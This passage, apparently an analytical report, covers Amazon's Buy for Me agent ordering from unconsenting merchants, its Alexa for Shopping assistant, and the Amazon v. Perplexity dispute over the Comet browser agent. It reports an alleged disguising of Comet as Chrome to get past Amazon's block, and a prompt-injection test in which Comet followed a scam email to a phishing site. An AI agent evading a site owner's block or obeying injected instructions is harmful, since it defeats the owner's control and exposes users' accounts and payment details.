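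That argument works better for links than for orders. A search engine that describes a shop badly sends it a disappointed visitor, but Amazon's agent leaves it with a paid order and a customer expecting a product it may not stock. Hackman, who works alone, said she might not have been able to handle a hundred sudden orders. Amazon could have listed links by default and asked permission before sending its agent to buy. Telling merchants about the scheme would also have removed its worst feature without requiring them to sign up. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that the approach was "very unlike Amazon", which normally has brands apply, wait for an invitation or set up their own listings.

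Some shops had arguably refused Buy for Me in advance. In July 2025 Shopify added a notice to the robots.txt files of the shops it hosts, as Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) reported. The notice prohibits "buy-for-me" agents and any process that completes payment "without a final review step". Amazon could answer that customers review the order on its checkout page before the agent pays. A Shopify engineer also described the notice as a comment for curious humans that changed no rules for bots, so it was a weak refusal at best.

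Big Cartel, which hosts shops for artists, later added a switch that lets sellers add a disallow rule for AmazonBuyForMe to their robots.txt files. Its help page, *AI Shield*, also recommends emailing Amazon.

ILSR wants governments to require permission for such listings. It points to laws on restaurant delivery, where companies such as DoorDash had listed restaurants without their consent. Scores of local governments and several states now forbid this. The comparison is close because restaurants also had to deal with customers who had ordered from another company's version of their menu.

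### The charge of a double standard

Amazon was meanwhile suing Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. It had said in that dispute that applications which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". Several merchants told Bloomberg that Amazon had failed to meet this same standard with them. Within days, most of the coverage included the charge of hypocrisy, and IBTimes UK headlined its article *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*.

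Amazon didn't address the charge in its general statement, but its other statements suggest a decent answer. Buy for Me's orders and, apparently, its agent carry Amazon's name, while Amazon accused Perplexity of concealing its agent. Merchants who tell Amazon to stop can expect to be removed within days, while Perplexity went to court to defend its right to continue. Amazon's agent also generally reads public pages and checks out as a new customer, while Perplexity's Comet worked inside people's Amazon accounts. On this view, Amazon follows the same rule it asks others to follow, which is that agents should identify themselves and leave when a site's owner tells them to.

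The answer is strongest on accounts, where the two practices do differ. It is weaker on openness, because an agent that gives its name at checkout is open only with merchants who know what to look for, and Chua thought she was seeing card thieves. It is weakest on respecting merchants' decisions, because they can't make a decision about a programme they haven't been told about.

Amazon compares poorly with Perplexity in how it presents other companies' products. It creates a second page for a merchant's product, sometimes with a changed title or the wrong picture, and leaves the merchant to deal with customers who relied on it. Perplexity could fairly say that it had never published a mistaken version of Amazon's catalogue, since someone who used Comet to buy a rucksack on Amazon got the product described on Amazon's own page.

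ILSR suggested that Amazon might itself be violating the laws it had cited against Perplexity, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access. That argument seems weak for shop pages that anyone can open. It would be stronger for Gorin's wholesale pages if Amazon's software turned out to have got past the password. Liu called the legal position a grey area. By mid-January, Chua was discussing a class action with other owners and a lawyer.

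### The feeds of 11 March

On 11 March 2026, two days after a court temporarily barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, Amazon gave merchants a way to supply their own product data. Merchants who already used the feed firms Feedonomics, Salsify or CedCommerce could have the same feed sent to Shop Direct. This took little extra work because the format is close to Google Shopping's. Amazon said it would add more feed firms and a portal for merchants to send feeds directly.

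Feedonomics told its customers that until then merchants had "limited control" over how they appeared in Shop Direct. Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president of core shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon would get complete data from merchants instead of collecting it from the public internet. Amazon wanted this partly for Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, which uses such data to recommend products.

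| Complaint in January | Merchant who sends a feed | Merchant who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices and sold-out goods | Largely fixed, if the merchant's own records are right | Depends on when Amazon last read the website |
| Wrong pictures or descriptions | Less likely, because the merchant supplies them | Still possible |
| Relay addresses on Buy for Me orders | No change announced | No change announced |
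| Amazon never asked | Merchant has agreed | Merchant must still find out and opt out |

PPC Land described the feeds as formalising merchants' consent. That is true for merchants who send a feed, but Amazon didn't say that it would remove the listings it had made without permission or stop making more. Shop owners could now get accurate listings by joining the programme, but they still had to write to Amazon if they wanted no listings at all. Hackman, who had a handful of pieces on the site and no staff, probably wouldn't hire a feed firm.

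Amazon said in its announcement that Shop Direct included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and that customers could buy tens of millions of them through Buy for Me. In January, Amazon was still putting the Buy for Me figure at more than 500,000. Most of the public complaints came in the same few months, and they don't appear to have slowed Amazon down.

The new feeds can't account for these totals, because Amazon published the totals on the day it opened the feeds. Some merchants had asked to take part, and PPC Land mentions that merchants could previously build their own connection to Amazon, but few small shops would have gone to that trouble. Amazon had therefore probably taken most of the 100 million products from websites whose owners had not agreed to take part. PPC Land described the 400,000 merchants as "participating", though no one outside Amazon could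 know how many had agreed.

It was also unclear what merchants were gaining. Amazon said it had referred customers to other stores millions of times, but even 10 million referrals would average only 25 per merchant since the programme began. Kaziukėnas thought that the feeds improved Amazon's data but that "the benefit to merchants is not clear". Doerr wouldn't discuss plans to make money from the programme, but said she wanted her shopping agent to know about "all of the inventory that exists in the world". Some merchants will never send a feed, so Amazon would have to keep crawling to come close to that goal.

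## May to November 2026: Amazon's own assistant and its agreements with other companies

The shopping agent Doerr had in mind was Rufus, a chatbot that Amazon launched in 2024 to answer questions about products. Amazon upgraded it more than 50 times during 2025, according to PPC Land, adding a memory, price tracking and the ability to make purchases. On 13 May 2026, Amazon renamed Rufus Alexa for Shopping and combined it with Alexa+, the newer, AI-based version of its voice assistant. US customers could use it free, without a Prime membership or an Echo speaker.

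The new assistant appears by default in search, whereas Rufus users had to click a blue and orange icon, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon's software judges whether a customer has typed a question. "AA batteries" presumably still brings up a page of batteries, while "When did I last order AA batteries?" gets an answer from the customer's order history. Many people probably now use the assistant without intending to.

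### From answering questions to buying

Many of the assistant's features help customers choose between products. A customer looking for a rucksack can select several in the search results and compare their features, prices and reviews side by side. The assistant can also write a buying guide for a larger purchase such as a television. It shows up to a year of a product's price history, which can reveal that a sale price is just the usual price.

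The assistant can also add products to a customer's cart. If a customer asks it to "add my regular dog treats", it searches past orders and adds the treats. A customer can also set up what Amazon calls a Scheduled Action, such as adding pet food to the cart every month, or adding a sunscreen if its price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. In both cases the customer still has to check out. Auto-Buy completes the purchase automatically once a product reaches a price the customer has set, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*.

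The assistant retains conversations across Amazon's website, app and Alexa devices. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent uses an Echo speaker to discuss a science fair, decides on a homemade volcano, and the next day asks the shopping app for supplies without explaining the project again. Customers can review these conversations. Amazon warns in *About Alexa for Shopping* that the assistant "may not always get things right".

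On 29 October, Amazon added more than 100 functions to Alexa for Shopping for US customers. *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* (Walk-Morris, 2026) lists managing subscriptions, changing delivery instructions and answering billing questions among them. An outside agent could do these tasks only by logging in to the customer's account.

On 6 November, Amazon also began letting some US customers text the assistant, and it planned to extend this to millions more within weeks. Customers can send a photograph of a recipe to have the ingredients added to their cart, or complete a purchase by text, according to *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (James, 2026). Walmart had launched a text-ordering service in 2022. The feature probably appeals to Amazon because customers can order without opening its app, which is also much of what outside agents offer.

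### Shop Direct and advertising inside the assistant

Customers can find Shop Direct listings through the assistant as well as in ordinary search results. In the app and on the website, the assistant can suggest products from other companies' shops and, for eligible products, start a Buy for Me order. Customers who text the assistant can also see Shop Direct products. In its May announcement, Amazon says only that the agent uses the customer's "primary address and credit card", so it is unclear whether customers still confirm these on Amazon's checkout page first.

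This gives Amazon another use for merchants' product data. Someone who asks the assistant for a present for a friend who likes candles might discover Jenni Kayne without already knowing to search for the brand, which could help a small merchant a good deal. Amazon hasn't published how often the assistant recommends Shop Direct products or how it chooses between them and similar goods in Amazon's own store.

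Amazon also sells advertising in the assistant. Amazon Ads told advertisers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that their existing sponsored campaigns were automatically eligible to appear in conversations with the assistant. It also offers sponsored prompts in search results and on product pages. Tapping a prompt opens a conversation about a brand or product. Amazon Ads reported that almost one in five people who use a prompt then ask the assistant more about the brand.

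A customer can get help from Amazon's assistant in choosing a rucksack and still see paid suggestions. Advertising is the part of Amazon's income most threatened by outside agents. The paid suggestions create a conflict of interest in the assistant's recommendations, as they already do in Amazon's search results. Auto-Buy is an exception because the customer isn't looking at advertisements when the price drops.

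### How many people use it

Amazon has published most of its figures for the assistant with its quarterly results. Amazon (2026) gave the totals for 2025 in February.

| Published | Users | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Amazon | 250 million so far that year | Users 60% more likely to complete a purchase |
| February 2026, Amazon | More than 300 million in 2025 | Nearly $12bn in "incremental annualized sales" |
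| July 2026, Amazon | Active users nearly doubled in a year | Interactions up more than fivefold; US users spend over 40% more per order |
| October 2026, Constantin | More than 400 million in 12 months | Interactions up 570%; US users spend 50% more per order |

The 400 million figure almost certainly includes people who used Rufus. It covers twelve months beginning around November 2025, but Amazon only introduced the name Alexa for Shopping, to US customers, in May 2026. The United States has about 340 million people, so the total must include customers abroad, where Amazon had offered Rufus in several countries. About a week after the May launch, Amazon was already calling Rufus's 300 million users "Alexa for Shopping customers". The figure is best read as the number of people who used Amazon's shopping assistant under either name, including those who asked it only one question all year.

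A 570% increase means 6.7 times as many interactions. Some of that probably comes from the move into the search bar, because questions that people once typed there without involving Rufus may now count. The move is unlikely to explain all of it, because Amazon reported a fivefold worldwide increase for April to June, and the US search bar changed only halfway through that period.

Amazon's February figure of $12 billion was "annualized", meaning that Amazon took the sales from some period and calculated what they would come to over a year. If the assistant brought in an extra $1 billion in December, for instance, that would be $12 billion annualized, even if it had brought in much less in every earlier month. By May, Amazon had dropped the word and was telling other retailers that its assistant "drove nearly $12 billion in incremental sales" in 2025. The February wording is safer. Even as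 a full year's sales, $12 billion would equal only about 2% of the $588 billion in sales that Amazon's North American and international businesses made in 2025.

"Incremental" means sales that would not have happened without the assistant, and Amazon has not published how it estimated them. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon based an earlier estimate of $10 billion on tracking customers' purchases for seven days after they used Rufus. Someone who shops on Amazon every week will nearly always buy something within seven days of asking a question. Unless Amazon subtracted the purchases such customers would have made anyway, the total is too high, perhaps by a lot.

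### Why larger orders don't show that the assistant works

The comparison of spending per order has a similar problem, because customers choose whether to use the assistant. Suppose a shop has 500 customers. A hundred are frequent buyers, who each place four orders a month averaging $60. The other 400 are occasional buyers, who each place one order a month averaging $30. The shop introduces an assistant that has no effect on what anyone buys. Frequent buyers are on the site more, so 80% of them try it, compared with 20% of occasional buyers.

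| | Use the assistant | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent buyers | 80 people, 320 orders, $19,200 | 20 people, 80 orders, $4,800 |
| Occasional buyers | 80 people, 80 orders, $2,400 | 320 people, 320 orders, $9,600 |
| Total | 400 orders, $21,600 | 400 orders, $14,400 |
| Average order | $54 | $36 |

In a hypothetical case, frequent buyers spend $60 an order and occasional buyers spend $30, whether or not they use the assistant. Users still spend 50% more per order than non-users, the same gap that Amazon reported, only because a larger share of them are frequent buyers. The gap could also grow from one quarter to the next, as Amazon's did from over 40% to 50%, just because the mix of users changed.

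The example assumes that frequent buyers place larger orders, which may not be true on Amazon, where a Prime member can order one pen at a time. But people also want more advice about laptops than about toothpaste, so customers who had recently consulted the assistant would tend to have larger orders even if all customers had the same habits. The figure of 60% for completed purchases has the same weakness, since a person who asks whether a rucksack will fit a 15-inch laptop is probably already close to buying the rucksack.

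Even so, the assistant may well increase spending, since a customer who finds the right product more quickly has some reason to come back. Amazon could test this by hiding the assistant from a random sample of customers for several months and comparing their total spending, after returns, with that of a similar sample who had it. The second group would have to include customers who ignored the assistant, because leaving them out would again let customers choose their own group. Total spending is a better measure than the average order, which would rise if the assistant merely led people to combine two small orders.

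In the invented shop, a random split would put about 50 frequent and 200 occasional buyers in each half. Each half would spend about $18,000 a month, and the 50% gap would disappear. If the half with the assistant spent $18,900 instead, and the difference was too large to be luck, the shop could credit the assistant with $900, or about $11 for each of the roughly 80 people in that half who used it.

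Amazon could easily run this test because it was already introducing text ordering to some customers before others. The test would be fair if Amazon picked the first group at random. Amazon has not published such an experiment, but large websites commonly run them, so it may already have the result and may have used it to estimate its incremental sales.

### What Amazon lets other companies do

While building up its own assistant, Amazon made several agreements with other companies over AI and shopping. In May it began offering retailers the Agentic Shopping Assistant on AWS, a kit for building assistants on their own websites. The kit includes a technical design, starter code and help from specialists, and Amazon says a retailer can have an assistant running in about 60 days. The first customer was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. It launched a gift adviser for Kate Spade on 13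 April, before Amazon announced the kit.

EMARKETER's *Amazon opens Agentic Shopping Assistant to outside retailers* described this as licensing the technology behind Alexa for Shopping. Amazon says only that the kit draws on lessons from its assistant, and that each retailer adds its own catalogue and rules. The kit helps Kate Spade sell its own goods but doesn't give Kate Spade's adviser access to Amazon's store. EMARKETER also thought the kit would let Amazon see more of how people shop elsewhere and make retailers more dependent on Amazon. Amazon says retailers keep their direct relationships with customers. It also warns them that without their own assistants they risk depending on "general-purpose answer engines", a risk similar to the one Amazon faces.

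Amazon gives outside AI more freedom to work for sellers and advertisers than for shoppers. On 23 September it announced a beta plug-in that brings Seller Assistant, its AI tool for marketplace sellers, into Anthropic's Claude. In *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, Westmoreland (2026) wrote that sellers could run their Amazon businesses from the AI tools they use every day. Amazon also provides a way for advertisers to connect outside agents to its advertising tools.

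Amazon evidently doesn't object in principle to outside AI working with private account data. It controls the connections that sellers and advertisers use, and the AI's work brings it more goods to sell or more advertising revenue. These arrangements let an outside AI system help a seller manage and advertise a range of rucksacks on Amazon, but they don't let it buy one there for a shopper.

The partnership with OpenAI is much larger. The two companies announced it on 27 February 2026, with a $50 billion investment by Amazon, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon reported that by October the partnership included a cloud agreement, the sale of OpenAI's models through Bedrock, and a preview of a service for businesses to build their own agents. None of these lets ChatGPT order from Amazon's store.

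Forrester suggested, as one of several possibilities, that ChatGPT might one day have an Amazon buy button. Amazon would have some reason to want one, since people already use ChatGPT to search for products. In Forrester's survey that February, 71% of US online adults had used Google to search for products in the past month and 54% had used Amazon, with ChatGPT third. But the button would also bypass Amazon's store pages. Neither company appears to have announced one.

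Amazon's cloud business, AWS, works with companies whose agents Amazon has opposed. Amazon announced a new AWS agreement with Perplexity in February, while it was suing the company, and one with Meta in October, after it had blocked Muse. It didn't say what either company would use the cloud services for. AWS also sells developers a payments feature that lets their agents complete transactions on their own.

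### Retailers that let outside agents in

A retailer that wants orders from outside agents can supply a product feed and accept orders through a shared checkout standard, which is a common set of messages for buying from many shops. To order a rucksack, for example, the agent sends the shop the chosen model and a delivery address, and the shop's system replies with the full price. Once the user approves, the agent passes on permission to charge that amount, and the shop takes the payment and sends the order. The agent doesn't have to navigate web pages or browse the customer's account, and the shop can refuse agents it hasn't approved.

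OpenAI published one such standard with the payments company Stripe in September 2025. Google announced another in January 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with companies including Walmart, Target and Shopify.

AI shopping services that work with retailers' agreement have also had trouble. The best-known was OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it on 4 March 2026 for Shopify merchants and other retailers. Forrester noted that it had lacked information about stock, so it couldn't tell whether an item was available.

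Shopify remained open to outside agents in late 2026 and welcomed Muse, though its 2025 robots.txt notice had ruled out agents that pay without a final review. Its merchants may not all share this position, since at least one had blocked orders from Buy for Me.

Walmart agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to sell its products through ChatGPT, and three months later it backed Google's standard, so it was clearly willing to sell through outside agents. The end of Instant Checkout closed one of those routes, and it is unclear how much an outside agent could buy from Walmart by late 2026.

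If Amazon adopted a shared checkout standard, it could identify each agent and block its access to customers' order histories, though Amazon would still lose the chance to show ads to the buyer. Jassy said in October that Amazon expected to work with general-purpose agents, but the company has not published terms for them to shop in its store.

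## July 2025 to September 2026: Amazon bars outside agents and loses an appeal against Perplexity

In July 2025, Amazon changed its site's code to keep out new agents from Google, after taking similar steps against Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*. This was more than a year before Jassy talked of working with general-purpose agents. Amazon made the changes in robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask named bots to stay away. By late August, it had added rules for bots from Meta, Huawei and the French AI company Mistral, and more rules for Google's bots. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the new rules, thought Amazon was too late to keep its data out of AI training but did not want to help anyone else build the future of shopping.

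In November Amazon blocked two more OpenAI bots, OAI-SearchBot, which supports OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while someone waits for an answer. It had already blocked GPTBot, which collects pages for training ChatGPT. Modern Retail cited a paper by OpenAI's economists, who found that these bots help to answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. The block has a downside for Amazon, since a person who asks ChatGPT for a laptop under $1,000 may now hear only about laptops in other shops.

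EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* pointed out that the new rules weren't legally binding. They were even less effective against an agent inside a customer's browser. Browsers don't normally check robots.txt before opening a page, and such an agent's requests come from the customer's own computer, usually with the customer already logged in.

### How Comet's assistant shops

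Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, released the Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and opens websites much as Chrome does. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can carry out tasks on those websites. The appeals court's opinion, written by Judge Smith, describes how the Assistant works on Amazon (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

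When a user asks the Assistant to buy a waterproof rucksack under 30 litres, for example, Comet loads a page of Amazon's search results. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step and send back an instruction, such as opening the third rucksack. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the rucksack's page from Amazon. The Assistant then takes another screenshot and repeats the cycle until it has placed the order.

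Perplexity based its defence on the fact that Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer, never directly with Perplexity's servers. But Perplexity's servers use successive screenshots to determine what the user's browser does on Amazon's site, and Amazon built its case on this.

### Consent, identity, accounts, data and refusal

Comet acted with its users' consent but without Amazon's. Before the browser came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it told the company again after the launch. Amazon's lawyer wrote in Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, that Perplexity had placed orders on Amazon in November 2024 through a feature called Buy with Pro. By Kaba's account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out unless the two companies reached terms.

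The Assistant did not tell Amazon that it was an AI agent. Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. He wrote that Amazon put up a technical block in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get around it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the label, and the appeals court did not decide the question. The timing suggests that the new version was a response to the block, though it may have had another purpose.

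The Assistant worked in the customer's own Amazon account, whereas Buy with Pro had used a few accounts that Perplexity managed, some with Prime membership. Kaba complained that the earlier arrangement broke Prime's terms and made returns difficult, because Amazon had no record of the customer placing the order. Comet's design presumably solved the returns problem, but it gave Perplexity's software access to far more private information.

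How much of that information Perplexity received depends on which pages the Assistant opened, since a screenshot includes whatever is on the page. Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Perplexity may have collected less than those terms allowed.

Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, blocked the Assistant, asked again in September 2025 and finally sent Kaba's letter. If Comet had identified itself as an AI agent, it would probably have had to stop shopping on Amazon altogether. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site. An agent that obeyed both rules could view products but couldn't log in to buy them. Perplexity could have tried to negotiate, since Amazon said it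 was open to discussing terms with AI companies, but Amazon had the power to shut off Perplexity's product.

### Amazon's suit and the argument about advertising

Kaba's letter, dated 31 October 2025, gave Perplexity until five o'clock on Monday 3 November to agree. Amazon sued on 4 November, which PPC Land mistakenly gives as the date of the letter. Amazon relied on the CFAA, the federal law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reported that Amazon told the court a trespass which "involves code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful.

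Amazon's complaints about how well Comet shopped were fairly mild. Kaba wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. These are reasons for customers to avoid Comet, but the affected customers had chosen to use it.

The security complaint was more serious. Kaba cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material it will read. In one reported test, Comet opened an obvious scam email, followed its link to a malicious website and asked the user for bank login details. It is worrying for an agent with this weakness to have access to an account with a stored card, even with the owner's permission.

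In its public statement on Comet, Amazon cited food-delivery apps as an example of services that respect other businesses' wishes. The example was a poor one, because lawmakers have passed laws to stop such apps from listing restaurants without their consent.

Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). In a wire report that Stockopedia carried, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Amazon's customers from using Comet, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Perplexity repeated the charge in its appeal brief and added that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

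Perplexity was probably right about at least part of Amazon's motive. Kaba never mentions advertising in the four-page letter, but complains that Comet interferes with a "carefully curated shopping experience", and brands pay Amazon a great deal to appear there. An analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), described losing the shopping interface to AI companies as a "major margins headwind" for Amazon and Walmart.

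But Amazon's motive matters less in court than in public debate, because liability under the CFAA doesn't depend on why a computer's owner wants to keep someone out. A shopkeeper may likewise be entitled to turn away a visitor for selfish reasons. Amazon's security concerns could also be valid even if advertising prompted it to take legal action. Perplexity's argument about motive would carry more weight in a competition case.

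### Judge Chesney's injunction

On the day it sued, Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out until the case ended. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it will suffer harm that money can't easily repair. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She had called it a close case in a tentative ruling, but her short written order was firm. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The law required Amazon to have lost at least $5,000, and she accepted that the hours its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet had cost far more than that.

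Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. To promote itself, it also had messages sent to its users' Facebook friends. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. The appeals court held that Facebook could revoke Power's permission to use its computers even though users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins with Power, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). No court had applied that holding to an AI agent before.

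Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had its users' permission and carried on after a letter from the site's owner. If Perplexity was the one entering Amazon's computers, *Power Ventures* weighed heavily against it. Chesney's order assumes that it was, without really arguing the point. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy called the order a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents. That is harsh, but the order does pass over the main difficulty, which is deciding who entered Amazon's computers.

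The order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to delete any customer data its agent had collected from password-protected parts of Amazon. It never came into force. Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court to pause it, and the court did so before the order was due to take effect on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The court later paused the order for the whole appeal. So when Amazon opened Shop Direct to product feeds on 11 March, it had won an injunction against Comet, but the Assistant could still shop on Amazon.

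### What it means to "access" a computer

Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. They sounded sceptical of Perplexity and challenged its comparison of a request to Comet with a search in Safari or Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). On 4 August they ruled in Perplexity's favour. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) described this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

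To win under the part of the CFAA it relied on, Amazon would have to prove five things:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", which covers nearly any computer connected to the internet.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

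Chesney had focused on whether Perplexity was authorised to access Amazon's computers. The appeals court considered only whether Perplexity had accessed them at all. If it hadn't, the court didn't need to decide whether it had permission.

Perplexity argued that "access" means getting into a computer system, a definition it took from *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. Its own computers had received pictures of pages that Amazon had already sent to a customer, but had never entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without Apple being considered the shopper.

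Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and the Assistant's shopping directions came from Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued that sending them through the customer's computer made no difference. It compared Perplexity to someone who mails a bomb and then blames the postman, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reported.

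Smith began with the word "whoever". The CFAA punishes whoever accesses a computer without permission, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be, so it can't break this law.

That conclusion doesn't clear Perplexity, because a company can enter a computer by using a tool, just as a burglar can enter a house by sending a drone through a window. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to get into Amazon's computers, and found that it wasn't on the facts before the court. The user enters Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but that alone does not amount to getting into Amazon's servers.

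This is the most important step in the opinion, and Smith gives it only a few sentences. But the route the data takes can't be enough to determine who has accessed an account. Suppose a woman lets her nephew in another city control her computer, and he clicks through Amazon to buy her a rucksack. His computer sends instructions to hers and receives pictures of her screen, but it never contacts Amazon. Most people would still say that the nephew had been in her Amazon account.

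Unlike Comet, the nephew is a person who makes his own choices. Smith treats the woman who uses Comet as the only person taking part in the purchase, with Perplexity supplying her with a very clever browser. Amazon puts Perplexity in the nephew's place because Perplexity runs the computers that do the choosing. The facts about screenshots fit both accounts. Smith's account is probably the more natural one when the user asks for a particular rucksack and watches the Assistant buy it, but it is less natural when the user asks for "something nice for a hiker" and leaves the Assistant to choose and buy it unsupervised.

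### The two Facebook cases

The lawyers argued largely over two earlier cases about Facebook, *Power Ventures* and *Meta v. BrandTotal*. A federal trial court in California decided *BrandTotal* in 2022. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded information Facebook sent to users as they used the site normally.

| | Power Ventures | BrandTotal's 2021 extension | Comet's Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
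| What it did | Had promotional messages sent to users' Facebook friends | Recorded what Facebook had already sent to users | Searches Amazon and places orders |
| Who chose the actions | Power, once users agreed to share the promotion | Users, by browsing as usual | Perplexity's servers, carrying out the user's request |
| Result under the CFAA | Power was liable | The court declined to impose liability | Perplexity probably isn't liable |

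Comet falls between the two. It does more than record what a customer looks at, so Smith agreed that *BrandTotal* wasn't a perfect match. He also had to show that Comet's case was different from *Power Ventures*, because an ordinary panel of the Ninth Circuit has to follow the court's earlier decisions.

Smith wrote that *Power Ventures* differed "in several respects", but he numbered only one. The judges in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether it had permission. Courts generally treat a point that earlier judges only assumed as still open. But this is a difference between the two opinions, and it shows little difference between Power's software and Perplexity's. Smith conceded that the older opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

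Smith could have better distinguished the case from *Power Ventures* by whose computer made the connection. Facebook had tried to block Power's own internet addresses, which suggests that Power's computers connected to Facebook directly, whereas Comet connects from the customer's computer. Smith carefully describes Comet's arrangement elsewhere in the opinion but doesn't use it to explain why *Power Ventures* had the opposite outcome. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling and noted that it stopped short of the outright rejection of *Power Ventures* some had wanted.

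### Criminal law, California law and harm

The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it, and its words must mean the same thing in criminal and civil cases. Courts therefore apply the rule of lenity, which means they read a truly ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Smith thought that Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, was new and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

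Smith also worried about Comet's users. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked Comet to buy a rucksack was helping it do so, and a prosecutor might charge that customer with conspiracy or aiding a crime. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to this. His argument is a good one, even though such a prosecution may be hard to imagine, because a reading of the law that makes criminals of people shopping with their own money in their own accounts is probably wrong.

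The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, with less discussion. This may be the weakest part of the opinion. The CDAFA also forbids causing a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. An instruction from Perplexity's servers to open the third rucksack listing does seem to cause some input to Amazon's servers. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but said the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that the answer was the user. He didn't explain why the user and Perplexity couldn't both have caused it.

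The judges then found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had statements that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery. Smith compared this with an older case in which customs officers held up goods that a company had already promised to new customers, who were bound to be annoyed with the company. Here, though, someone who chose to let Comet shop for them might well blame Comet for a poor choice.

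On security, Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. Smith gave the evidence some weight, but not much. That seems fair for a request to shut a product out before trial, but it doesn't show that Comet was safe, since an attack that nobody has yet tried on Amazon might still work there.

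The remaining factors were the hardship to each side and the public interest. Smith held that an injunction would stop Perplexity from fully operating a product it had spent large sums on, and would reduce consumer choice. Both conclusions depend heavily on his view that Amazon would probably lose. Perplexity had made a similar criticism of Chesney's ruling for Amazon, saying she let her view of who would win decide everything else.

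### What the ruling left open

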